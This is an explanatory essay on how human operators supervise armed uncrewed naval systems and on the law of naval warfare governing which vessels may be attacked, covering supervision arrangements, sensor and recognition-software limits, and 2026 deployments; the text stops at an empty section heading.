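# Human supervision as a safeguard against unlawful attacks by autonomous naval systems

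## Autonomous naval systems and where a human supervises them

Autonomous naval systems are boats, submersibles and weapons that do some of their work at sea without a person directing each action. They include sea mines and the small uncrewed boats that the United States first used in combat in July 2026. Some only watch and measure. Others carry explosives, and a few can find and attack a target with little human help. The usual assurance about armed systems is that a person will approve each attack or be able to stop it.

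The law of naval warfare allows attacks on military objectives, which are objects whose nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An illegitimate target is a vessel, object or person that the same law forbids attacking in the circumstances, such as a hospital ship doing only medical work. A person at a console safeguards against unlawful attack only if they would stop an attack on such a ship.

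### What the systems do by themselves

A remote operator or onboard software steers an uncrewed surface vessel (USV). The Corsair, a small USV built by the Texas company Saronic, is 24 feet long and has a range of over 1,000 nautical miles, a payload of 1,000 pounds and a speed of 35 knots, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). Larger USVs can stay at sea for months. Military Times reported that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, described medium-sized USVs as craft for "scouting, screening, and striking" in the US Navy's February 2026 Fighting Instructions.

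Caudle's instructions assign uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) to survey, mine warfare and denying an enemy the use of a stretch of water. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao said in October 2026 that UUVs had cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged UUV has to rely on its own software for long periods.

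A crew fires a homing missile or torpedo at a target, or towards an area where it expects one. A seeker, the sensor in the weapon's nose, then picks up a radar echo, heat or propeller noise, and the weapon steers towards whatever fits its settings. A mine does not travel to its target. Many modern mines carry sensors for the magnetic field, sound or water pressure of a passing hull, and explode when the readings match a stored pattern. The crew that laid the mine may be far away by then.

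Automatic ship defences have to work within seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for defence against incoming missiles, can detect, track and fire without further orders once the crew has put it in automatic mode. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, groups Phalanx with Israel's Iron Dome as systems that may permit human control but often operate too fast for a human to keep up.

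Navies have long owned weapons that fire or detonate without anyone approving each attack. But a mine stays roughly where the crew put it, and Phalanx fires at things that come close to its own ship. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) allowed to attack the same way could cross hundreds of miles of shipping lanes and meet fishing boats, ferries and tankers.

### An attack, step by step

Suppose an armed USV is patrolling a strait in wartime and its radar detects a fast-moving boat. There are a number of steps between detecting the boat and striking it, and a person can supervise several of them.

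| Step | What happens | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Radar, sonar or cameras sweep an area. | Set the area, the hours and the permitted kinds of target beforehand. |
| Detect | A signal stands out from the background: something is there. | Usually nothing; software raises the contact. |
| Track | Software joins successive detections into a course and speed. | Watch the track and notice odd behaviour. |
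| Classify | Software sorts the contact by type, such as fishing boat or missile boat. | Correct a wrong label. |
| Identify | Software or a person works out which vessel it is and whose. | Compare camera images, radio calls and the ship's own broadcasts. |
| Decide | A person or the software settles whether to attack. | Approve, refuse or veto, depending on the arrangement. |
| Release | The weapon leaves its launcher, or an explosive boat starts its final run. | Withhold release. |
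| Homing | The seeker or the boat's guidance closes on the target. | Abort, if the weapon accepts such an order and a link exists. |
| Damage assessment | Sensors show what the weapon hit and how badly. | Prevent a second attack. |

Classifying a vessel is easily confused with identifying it, and the difference can decide whether an illegitimate target is attacked. "Fast boat, twelve metres" is a classification that fits a naval attack craft, but it may fit a smuggler's boat or a neutral country's coastguard launch just as well. Ships also broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but this information comes from whoever is aboard and may be false.

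An error in one step also carries into the later steps. An operator who steps in at "decide" usually sees a symbol, a label and perhaps an image, all of which the earlier steps produced. If the software merged two boats into one track, the operator may be judging a vessel that does not exist.

Release and homing are harder to separate for explosive boats, because the boat is the weapon. This can help the supervisor, who could turn a USV away in the last minute of its run if the link is working, whereas many torpedoes cannot be turned away once they are in the water.

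### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort supervision into three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only if a person approves. It may search, track and classify by itself, but it must then send a proposal to attack a particular contact, called a nomination, and hold fire until it receives an answer. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, once someone has activated the system, no one can approve or stop an individual attack. The operator is the person who approves or vetoes attacks, whether from a nearby ship or another continent.

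The default action, which is what the system does when the operator does nothing, matters a great deal. The patrolling USV's operator might be dealing with another alarm, or the console might have frozen. With a human in the loop, the USV then doesn't attack and the fast boat gets away, so people may die if it was an enemy attack craft. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead, and it kills the boat's crew even if they belong to the neutral coastguard.

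In-the-loop systems, which attack only with human approval, are better for anyone aboard an illegitimate target. Navies still have a reason to want systems that can fire without approval, because a crew with a missile seconds away has no time to wait for it. Requiring approval also does not guarantee that the operator will think before giving it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote the American delegation to international talks on these weapons, which warned that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgment.

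Sources use these labels differently. Imura, in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, describes "in the loop" as continuous remote operation by a human. This is narrower than the sense above, because it excludes a boat that steers itself for a week but needs human approval before firing. *Warfare* classifies a self-aiming rifle as "on the loop". The rifle times its own shot but will not work until a human selects the target, so it is in the loop under the definition based on approval.

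*Warfare* considers a harder case, a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in an area but that a commander can turn off. It concludes that the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets on its own, and adds that the difference between on and out of the loop is generally one of degree. That seems right, but a design document can describe a veto the same way whether the operator has ten minutes or half a second to use it, even though with half a second the human is out of the loop for any practical purpose.

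The human's role may also affect whether an uncrewed vessel legally counts as a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have an officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's Maritime Self-Defense Force, concludes that an uncrewed vessel can meet this definition with a human in or on the loop, but currently cannot with the human out of the loop. He also notes that the legal status of uncrewed vessels as warships remains uncertain.

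### Steering and attacking

Much of what manufacturers and newspapers call autonomy at sea concerns steering. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish at least four functions in a weapon system (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which can be autonomous or not. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger autonomously, and some also navigate autonomously, but people choose the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, by contrast, uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but according to Firlej and Taeihagh its trigger is not autonomous.

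Some claims about autonomous boats concern only navigation. Hindustan Times' *What are Corsair sea drones?*, for example, lists three ways of controlling a sea drone: remote piloting, following a set route with an operator able to intervene, and full autonomy, in which onboard software identifies obstacles and adjusts course. A boat that is "fully autonomous" in this sense could still need a person's approval for every attack, and a remotely piloted boat could carry a weapon that picks its own target after launch.

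In June 2026, a month before the Corsair model's first strike, one of these boats reached two American aviators whose helicopter had crashed near the Strait of Hormuz and carried them to a place where another helicopter could pick them up. The rescue required the boat to navigate but not to identify targets, so its success is no evidence that the boat can tell a patrol craft from a fishing boat.

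The US Navy is planning for autonomy beyond steering. Caudle has said it will use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do by itself, depending partly on whether the unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and "deliver effects" (a military term that includes attacking) without waiting for headquarters. It is unclear from Military Times's description of the levels whether an uncrewed craft at any of them may attack without a person's approval.

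### Combat use and deployments in 2026

On 12 July 2026 three Corsairs carrying explosives struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described the target as a submarine and ship maintenance facility and the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat. Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) reports that the boats attacked a docked Ghadir-class midget submarine from different angles while an aircraft filmed from above. CENTCOM called the strike successful, but The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) notes that CENTCOM's video ends without a damage assessment.

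How much of this the boats did by themselves is not public. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) describes the Corsair as able to run autonomously or under remote supervision. Sandboxx's *Firm behind Navy drone which took out an Iranian sub* adds that it can operate in swarms and be controlled remotely over a two-way data link, with a human in the loop for some decisions. Both articles describe what the model can do, but the accounts consulted do not say who steered the three boats that day, who approved the attack, or how late anyone could have called it off.

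Even a full account might be of little help in understanding supervision in open water, because a maintenance facility in a naval base does not move and planners can study it for weeks before launch. The supervisor is left to watch for changes on the way in, such as a civilian boat crossing the path. The Maritime Executive interpreted the choice of weapon as a sign that the base had become easy to reach by sea and was a suitable place to try something new. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, was also cautious about the war's public examples, telling Military Times that there is not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of USVs for strike.

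The maritime security firm Ambrey told The War Zone (2026) in March that a Marshall Islands-flagged oil tanker was the first ship struck by an Iranian uncrewed surface vessel (USV) in the conflict.

On 13 August, CENTCOM (2026) announced "efforts to establish" Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational unit that will use one-way attack drones above, on and below the sea. It builds on Task Force Scorpion Strike, the American attack-drone squadron that CENTCOM set up in the Middle East in December 2025. Staff from the United States and regional partners are to operate the drones, though CENTCOM was still consulting and inviting those partners when it made the announcement. CENTCOM did not state in the announcement who would approve an attack. This omission matters because an operator from one country might supervise a craft that belongs to another.

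The third development is a much larger vessel. In October Cao said that the carrier strike group of the USS Theodore Roosevelt had become the first to deploy with a large USV, and added: "Imagine having more guns out there." The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies the vessel, on the word of an unnamed person familiar with it, as the Seahawk, a 145-ton craft 42 metres long from the defence company Leidos. According to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the Navy disclosed neither the vessel nor its payload. (Reports also disagree on when the group left San Diego: late September in The Straits Times, 8 October in The Maritime Executive.)

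If the vessel is the Seahawk, the public record shows little beyond its ability to sail autonomously. Leidos designed its machinery to run for months without maintenance or a crew, and delivered the ship unarmed in 2021, chiefly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Its configuration for this voyage has not been published, according to The Maritime Executive. Cao's remark about guns may describe an armed ship or only an ambition to arm one.

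### Four conditions for a working safeguard

Whatever the craft, a person who is supposed to stop a wrongful attack has to get through the same sequence:

1. The operator learns of the attack in time to act.
2. The operator can recognise that the target is illegitimate.
3. The operator is willing to stop the attack and has the authority to do so.
4. The operator can get the order to the weapon, and the weapon can still obey it.

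All four have to hold in the same attack. An operator with a perfect picture and a jammed radio saves nobody, and neither does one with a perfect radio who takes a hospital ship for a troop transport. So the chances multiply. Write *p*₁ for the chance that the operator learns of a wrongful attack in time, and *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ for the chance that each later condition holds given that the earlier ones do. The chance that supervision stops the attack is then

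*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If each part of the safeguard works with probability 0.9 (an invented figure), *P* is about 0.66, so about a third of the wrongful attacks still happen.

That calculation is for a human on the loop, who has to complete every step within the veto window, the time between when the operator can first know of an intended attack and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. A human in the loop has an easier task until the weapon is released. The attack cannot begin without the operator hearing of it, and the operator can refuse without sending a message, because the attack cannot go ahead without approval. The operator still has to recognize an unlawful attack and be willing to refuse it, so the same invented figures give 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The improvement is smaller than the phrase "a human approves every attack" suggests, because requiring approval does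 not help an operator who mistakes a neutral freighter for an enemy supply ship. It also ends at release, because an operator who approves a torpedo shot and spots the mistake ten seconds later needs a way to reach the torpedo.

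## Which vessels may not be attacked, and how they are told apart

An operator can refuse or stop an unlawful attack only if they recognise that the law protects the target. A clear view of the ship may not be enough, because protection at sea often depends on what a vessel is doing. For example, a trawler fishing off its own coast is protected, but it may become a lawful target if its crew start reporting the positions of warships to their navy, even though it looks the same on a camera or radar screen.

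### Treaties and manuals

No single treaty covers fighting at sea. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949, which all states have ratified, protects hospital ships and wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea. Most rules about choosing targets are customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. Groups of experts have written these rules down in manuals.

The best-known manual on the law of naval warfare is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). It does not bind states, but it has shaped national military manuals, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. A small group of experts began updating it in 2019. Some of them left to write a rival, the Newport Manual Expert Group's *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*,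 because they found the work too slow and the scope for changing the rules too narrow. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who was one of them, gives this account in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024).

The US Naval War College published the Newport Manual in 2023 and a second edition in 2025. James Kraska, a co-author of the manual, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) as a statement of existing law, written for commanders and their staffs. He adds that it is meant to align the legal policies of the US Navy, NATO and allies such as Japan and Australia. An opposing navy may therefore read the same law differently.

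The San Remo Manual and the Newport Manual mostly agree on which vessels are lawful targets. Heintschel von Heinegg slightly overstates this agreement when he sees no noticeable differences, because his own article notes that the San Remo Manual protects ships that only clean up pollution, a category the Newport Manual does not recognise. Fink (2025), in a study of the Newport Manual, also finds that it departs from the San Remo Manual on attacking passenger vessels and on arming hospital ships. Anyone who programs a list of protected ships into a USV has to decide which manual to use.

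### Warships and merchant ships

Enemy warships are the simplest case. Under the San Remo Manual, they and naval auxiliaries (support vessels that armed forces own or control) are military objectives by nature, so an attacker does not have to wait for either to do something hostile. The operator still has to know which navy a warship belongs to, since several navies may use the same design and some may be neutral.

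A merchant vessel is a ship in commercial or private service, from a container ship to a yacht. It is a civilian object even if it flies the enemy's flag, and an attacker may strike it only if it has become a military objective. Paragraph 60 of the manual lists conduct that may have this effect:

- laying mines, cutting undersea cables or committing other belligerent acts for the enemy
- carrying troops or resupplying warships
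- gathering intelligence or relaying military communications
- sailing in a convoy that enemy warships or military aircraft protect
- refusing an order to stop, or resisting search or capture
- carrying weapons that could damage a warship
- otherwise making an effective contribution to military action, for example by carrying military materials

Neutral merchant ships have more protection. If a navy reasonably believes that one is breaching a blockade or carrying contraband (goods that a warring state may stop from reaching its enemy), it may attack only if it has warned the ship and the ship then intentionally and clearly refuses to stop, or resists search or capture. Before attacking a neutral ship that is helping the enemy's military action by carrying military materials, the navy must move the passengers and crew to a safe place if feasible, and should normally give a warning.

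Whether a gun can make a merchant ship a lawful target depends on the ship's nationality. An enemy merchant ship may be a lawful target if its gun could damage a warship, but under paragraph 69 of the San Remo Manual, being armed is no ground for attacking a neutral one. Software therefore cannot determine whether an attack is lawful from the gun alone, even if it recognises the gun perfectly.

A ship's flag does not always prove its nationality either. Under the manual, an enemy flag is conclusive evidence that a merchant ship is an enemy ship, but a neutral flag is only initial evidence that it is neutral. A commander who suspects a false flag may stop the ship and send people aboard to inspect its papers and cargo, a procedure called visit and search. If boarding is unsafe, the commander may divert the ship to a port and search it there. These rules reflect older law, under which navies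 mainly captured merchant ships and sank them only as a last resort. A 1936 rule agreed between states forbids a warship to sink a merchant vessel before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a safe place, unless the vessel persistently refuses to stop or actively resists search.

A small explosive boat is badly suited to this law because it has no crew to board and search a vessel. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, describe ways in which uncrewed craft can help, such as hailing a vessel through a loudspeaker or watching its far side while a boarding party works, but these all assume a crewed ship is nearby. The legal right to visit and search belongs to warships and military aircraft, and Kraska reports that the Newport Manual treats the expendable explosive boats used in the war in Ukraine as weapons, not warships.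 An operator who has only such a boat can either attack a suspicious freighter or let it go, even though the lawful response would often be to search it.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as helping the enemy. Doswald-Beck's (1995) published explanation of the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* records that the drafters considered a category for merchant ships integrated into the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining effort". They found that it needed thorough discussion, and some participants tended to exempt merchant ships with no direct connection to the conflict. The final list omits the phrase "war-sustaining". The Newport Manual discusses war-sustaining activity at length. According to Kraska, it concludes that if Ukraine was behind the 2022 attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, the pipelines were lawful targets because they contributed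 to Russia's war-sustaining effort.

An operator may see an enemy tanker carrying crude oil for export. The income from the oil will help pay for the war, though the oil itself will not fuel a warship. Even if sensors confirmed the ship, the cargo and the buyer with certainty, careful lawyers could disagree about whether the tanker may be attacked. The operator therefore needs an answer from their own government before the patrol starts.

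### Vessels exempt from attack

Paragraph 47 of the San Remo Manual exempts some enemy vessels from attack, including hospital ships, small coastal rescue craft and other medical transports, passenger ships carrying only civilians, small coastal fishing boats and local trading boats. It also exempts ships on religious, philanthropic or non-military scientific missions, ships carrying specially protected cultural property, the pollution vessels mentioned above, lifeboats and life rafts, and vessels that have surrendered. A vessel is also exempt if it has a safe conduct, which is an agreement between the warring parties to let that ship pass.

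It is hard to tell from the outside that a ship has safe conduct. Near the end of the Second World War, an American submarine with a full crew and a human commander sank the *Awa Maru*, a Japanese ship that had been promised safe passage. The Newport Manual cites the sinking as negligent. To spare the ship, the person firing had to know about the agreement protecting it and realize that it covered the vessel ahead.

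Exempt vessels keep their protection on three conditions. They must be innocently employed in their normal role, submit to identification and inspection when required, and neither intentionally hamper the movement of combatants nor disobey orders to stop or move out of the way. But breaking a condition does not make a vessel an immediate target. Under paragraph 52, an attacker may strike it only if all of the following are true:

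1. Diverting or capturing the vessel is not feasible.
2. No other method of exercising military control is available.
3. The breach is so grave that the vessel has become a military objective, or the attacker may reasonably assume that it has.
4. The expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is not disproportionate to the military advantage.

The first two conditions concern the attacker's own forces, so the operator cannot assess them from information about the target alone. A sensible test is whether any ship or aircraft available to the commander could divert or capture the vessel, and to apply it the operator needs to know where those forces are. A navy might argue instead that capture is never feasible for an explosive boat operating alone, but then a civilian crew would lose protection because the navy sent a weapon that can only explode.

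Hospital ships have stronger protection still. An attacker must first warn the ship, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the ship ignores the warning. Even then, an attack is a last resort, subject to the same four tests. Hospital ships are also easier to recognise than most vessels, because the Second Geneva Convention requires states to notify the other side of the ships' names and descriptions in advance, paint them white and mark them with large dark red crosses or an equivalent emblem. A hospital ship keeps its protection if guards on deck carry weapons to keep order or to defend themselves and the patients, so an image of rifles on board is poor evidence of a breach.

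Fishing boats are small and numerous, and they carry no protective emblem. The law protects small ones that work near the coast, though a naval commander in the area may regulate and inspect them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes how China organises fishing vessels into a maritime militia that supports its navy, and notes that coastal fishing vessels lose protection if they are integrated into the enemy's naval force. A militia boat may have the same hull and nets as a civilian one. Evidence to tell them apart is more likely to come from weeks of watching their movements and radio traffic than from a camera in the last few minutes before an attack.

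If there is doubt about whether an exempt vessel is contributing to military action, paragraph 58 of the San Remo Manual requires the attacker to presume that it is not. An undecided operator in the loop complies by not approving the attack. With a human on the loop, the designers would have to make the software hold fire when its evidence is doubtful.

### Surrender and shipwreck

A warship is a lawful target until it surrenders, which can happen within minutes and in the middle of a fight. By custom, a ship may surrender by lowering its flag, raising a white one, or stopping its engines and answering the attacker's signals. Each of these signs can have another explanation. A burning frigate may stop because its engines have failed, and its flag may have burned with the mast. Its gun crew may still be fighting while others at the stern climb into rafts.

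The attacker also has reason to suspect a trick. Pretending to surrender or to be in distress in order to launch an attack is perfidy, which the law of war forbids. The San Remo Manual gives false distress signals and crews taking to life rafts as examples. A crew on a nearby ship could hold fire and order the frigate to train its guns away. An uncrewed boat allows the same exchange only if it has a radio or loudspeaker and an operator is listening. This matters most when the operator approved the attack before the surrender, because someone must now withdraw an approval that was lawful when given.

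People in the water are protected whichever side they belong to, as long as they refrain from hostile acts. The Second Geneva Convention covers shipwrecked members of armed forces, and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, extends this protection to civilians. The manual also forbids ordering that there be no survivors. After each engagement, the parties must take all possible measures without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick.

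Swimmers and rafts are hard to detect by radar because they are small and sit low among the waves. A heat camera may find them at short range. An armed USV returning for a second attack would therefore need to search the area around the target for survivors, and its operator would need to know about any rafts before ordering another strike.

### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

Three duties apply to every attack, including attacks on ships that are clearly warships. One of them, distinction, requires the attacker to tell military objectives apart from civilian objects and protected people, and to attack only military objectives. The San Remo Manual also bans weapons and tactics that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, which is one reason the law restricts mines.

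Precautions are the practical steps that make distinction possible. Under paragraph 46, "those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack" must take all feasible measures to find out whether anything other than a military objective is in the area. They must do everything feasible to limit the attack to military objectives, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or reduce harm to civilians. The duty falls on the planners as well as on the operator at the console. (Whether the law requires a human to make each decision is a separate and disputed question.)

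Uncrewed craft may help to tell vessels apart. Schmitt and Goddard point out that using one to verify a target may be a precaution that the law requires. Because a USV puts no crew at risk, it can go close to a suspicious boat and send back pictures, and its owner can wait for the other side to fire first. This advantage depends on using the craft to look before anyone decides to attack. If the boat makes one fast approach and explodes at the end, the operator has very little time to study the best pictures.

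Proportionality applies even when the operator has identified the target correctly. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If an enemy minelayer is moored beside a ferry, the minelayer is a lawful target, but the operator needs some idea of how many people are on the ferry and how far the blast will reach. A camera can show that the ferry's lights are on, but it can't count the people below deck. If it becomes apparent after launch that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Kraska reports that the Newport Manual's second edition treats proportionality at sea as different from proportionality on land, so a navy cannot simply copy its army's method for judging it.

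The most detailed treaty rules on these duties are in Articles 48 to 67 of Additional Protocol I, which cover the conduct of hostilities. Under Article 49(3), these rules apply to sea warfare that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and to attacks from the sea against targets on land. They do not otherwise change the law of armed conflict at sea. Naval powers insisted on this limit during the 1974 to 1977 negotiations because they regarded blockades and attacks on merchant ships as subjects with their own rules.

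For states that have joined the Protocol, which the United States has not, these treaty rules therefore apply to a USV attack on a port but generally not to one on a freighter in mid-ocean. Article 57(4) does address operations at sea, but it requires "all reasonable precautions," while the rest of the article requires all feasible ones. The 1987 Red Cross commentary describes the "reasonable" standard as slightly less demanding.

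Lawyers have argued over the limit ever since. In the 1980s Elmar Rauch contended that blockades and the seizure of cargo affect civilians on land far more than naval bombardment does, so the Protocol must cover those measures. Henri Meyrowitz replied that one sentence in a treaty could not overturn the whole customary law of naval warfare, especially when the negotiators had tried not to change it. The dispute has limited effect on individual attacks, because customary versions of the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality are widely accepted as applying at sea, according to Schmitt and Goddard. The San Remo drafters also copied the Protocol's definition of a military objective word for word.

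### What the sensors can show

Radar gives a contact's position, course, speed and approximate size. Cameras can show the shape of the hull, markings, visible weapons and people on deck, if the craft is close enough and the air is clear. Sonar picks up the noise of engines and propellers, which can suggest a type of ship and occasionally an individual one. Radio receivers can detect a naval radar, although many warships also carry the same navigation radars as merchant ships. AIS gives the name and identity number that the vessel broadcasts.

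Small USVs also see less far than ships because they sit low in the water. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is roughly

*d* = 3.57 × √*h*,

where *h* is the height of the camera in metres. A camera two metres above the water has a horizon about 5 km away, compared with about 18 km for a lookout at 25 metres. The upper parts of a tall ship come into view earlier, but a fishing boat may not. A Corsair at its top speed of 35 knots would cover 5 km in under five minutes. An aircraft or another ship can extend the view, provided that its pictures reach the operator.

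The table sets the legal conditions, mainly from the San Remo Manual, beside what these sensors can contribute.

| Category | When the law allows an attack | What sensors may show | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship or auxiliary | At any time, unless it is exempt or has surrendered | Hull shape, weapons, naval radar, engine noise; often no AIS | Whose navy it belongs to; whether it is surrendering |
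| Enemy merchant ship | Only if its conduct, cargo or use makes it a military objective | Type of ship, flag, route, convoy, visible weapons, AIS name | Whether it carries military supplies or gathers intelligence |
| Neutral merchant ship | Only for specified conduct; for suspected contraband or blockade-running, only after a warning and a clear refusal or resistance | The same, plus a course towards a blockaded port | Whether the flag is genuine; whether the crew understood the warning |
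| Hospital ship | As a last resort, after a grave breach and an ignored warning | White hull and emblems in good light; AIS name to compare with the notified list | Whether a breach occurred; whether capture is possible |
| Passenger ship with only civilians | Only after a grave breach, if diversion, capture and other control are impossible | Large hull, regular route, AIS name | Whether troops are aboard |
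| Small coastal fishing boat | Same test as for the passenger ship | Small echo, slow or irregular course, nets; often no AIS | Whether it is working for the enemy's navy |
| Surrendered vessel | Not while it remains surrendered | Lowered or white flag, stopped engines, people in boats | Whether it has surrendered, broken down or set a trap |
| Shipwrecked people | Not while they refrain from hostile acts | Heat or small shapes at short range; little on radar | Whether people in a small boat are survivors or still fighting |

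Sensors work best when a vessel's identity settles its status. A ship whose appearance and AIS name match a notified hospital ship deserves protection unless there is strong evidence against it. Sensors are worst at determining cargo and intention, since a freighter carrying missiles can have the same hull, speed and engine noise as one carrying tractors.

A submerged UUV has even less information for identifying ships, because at depth it cannot see a red cross on a hull far above it or receive AIS. Unless it comes up to look, it may have to distinguish a hospital ship from a troop transport by sound alone, even though the two may have been built as sister ships with the same engines.

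### Recognition software and AIS

Recognition software learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs, radar images or recordings of propeller noise. Developers then test it on new examples and usually report the share it labels correctly as its accuracy. A navy may cite that figure as evidence that its system can tell ships apart.

An overall accuracy figure can hide the most serious errors. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pictures, ten of them of hospital ships, software that labels all ten as cargo ships and gets everything else right is 99% accurate, even though it recognised no hospital ships. Test results are more useful when they give the error rate for each kind of vessel and show which kinds the software confuses. This matters because mistaking a ferry for a landing ship could kill hundreds of people, while mistaking a tanker for a bulk carrier is usually harmless.

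A simple classifier can only assign labels it has learned, so it will give an unfamiliar kind of vessel one of those labels and may report high confidence. Designers can add an "unknown" option, but they must test it on vessels they deliberately left out of the training set. A navy that trained its software mostly on large ships in the open ocean would have little reason to trust its labels for wooden fishing boats in foreign coastal waters.

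Weather can make vessels harder to tell apart. Rain, haze, glare and spray obscure a camera's view, and waves return radar echoes that can hide a small boat. Schmitt and Goddard list visibility, depth, temperature and salinity among the conditions that affect an uncrewed craft's sensors. They argue that the legal review of a new weapon has to examine how the sensors, the weapon and any human controller perform together, because parts that work well on other ships may not work well as one system. A laboratory score on sharp photographs is a poor guide to how a wet camera will perform on a small boat bouncing through waves at 35 knots, so the system has to be tested on that boat, in that weather, and at the range where someone must decide whether to attack.

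AIS broadcasts a ship's identity, but a missing signal is weak evidence that a vessel is hostile. International rules require AIS on larger commercial ships and on passenger ships, but warships do not have to use it, and many small fishing boats have no set. A vessel without a signal could therefore be a warship, a fishing boat, a ship with a broken transmitter, or a tanker whose captain has switched it off for fear of attack.

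A signal can also be false, because the crew enter the ship's name and type, and the position normally comes from satellite navigation, which an outsider can jam or imitate. Heintschel von Heinegg's Lieber Institute article gives the example of a false GPS signal that lures a ship into mined waters, which the Newport Manual would treat as an attack. That ship's crew would be broadcasting the wrong position without knowing it. An operator who sees a freighter's AIS position jump several miles can therefore tell that something is wrong, but not whether the crew caused it.

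Camera and AIS identifications may also be less independent than they look. Developers often label radar images of ships by matching them to AIS records, so false records can put wrong labels into the training data. When the software later agrees with a ship's AIS broadcast, that may be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

The San Remo Manual permits some deception as a ruse of war, but it forbids warships to launch an attack under a false flag, and forbids them at all times to pose as hospital ships, passenger ships carrying civilians and several other protected vessels. Ordinary merchant ships are not on that list, so a warship may disguise itself as one as long as it does not attack in that disguise. An operator therefore cannot treat a civilian appearance as proof that a ship is civilian, but firing whenever the appearance might be false would remove protection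 from every real merchant ship. It is safer to treat a plausible civilian identity on AIS as a reason to hold fire and look further, and a missing or odd signal only as a reason to look further. The military disadvantage is that an enemy who lies well can get closer.

### Is the sea an easy setting?

People who favour autonomous weapons at sea often contrast the ocean with a city, where soldiers and civilians share the same streets. There is something to this. Schmitt and Goddard note that civilians and civilian ships are usually absent from much of the sea, and that a legal review may take this into account when judging whether a weapon can be used lawfully at all. They give the example of a convoy of enemy warships and merchant vessels far from land. All of its members are lawful targets, so an uncrewed craft would not have to tell them apart. (A hospital ship travelling nearby would still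 be protected, so the craft would have to exclude it.)

Schmitt and Goddard also caution that in busy sea lanes and straits, a navy must consider the civilians who are actually present. Navies also have strong reasons to fight there. About 80% of world trade moves by sea, and civilian crews have often faced the highest risks in naval wars, according to *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), an article from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Marshall Islands-flagged tanker that an Iranian USV struck in 2026 was part of this commercial traffic.

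The comparison with a city also conflates two different dangers. Having few civilians near a warship means the blast will accidentally kill fewer of them, but it does not help if the operator has mistaken a ferry for the warship, because then the civilians are inside the target. For such mistakes, the share of vessels that are civilian matters more than the number of people per square kilometre. If a strait holds 100 vessels and three of them are enemy warships (invented figures), it is almost empty compared with a city, but 97 of the 100 contacts that the software has to sort are not enemy warships.

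A navy could try to simplify identification by warning all ships to leave an area, but it would still have to distinguish lawful targets from protected vessels there. In April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain announced that it would regard any unauthorised ship or aircraft in a zone around the islands, including civilian ones, as hostile and liable to attack. Heintschel von Heinegg writes that, taken at face value, this was an impermissible "free-fire zone". The San Remo Manual allows zones as an exceptional measure but applies the same law inside them as outside. According to Kraska, the Newport Manual likewise holds that Russia may not attack civilian or neutral vessels in its exclusion zone in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov unless they are military objectives. A warning may persuade most ships to stay away, which makes the remaining contacts more suspicious, but an operator still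 cannot tell from this whether a boat in the zone is a minelayer or a fishing boat whose radio was off.

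## Approving each attack: the human in the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack a vessel until an operator approves its proposal, called a nomination. If the software wrongly nominates a fishing boat whose radio is off, the crew are safe only if the operator refuses. The strength of this safeguard therefore depends on how often operators refuse mistaken nominations. No navy seems to publish that figure, but experiments on people who receive automated advice give some idea of what it could be.

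### One approval from start to finish

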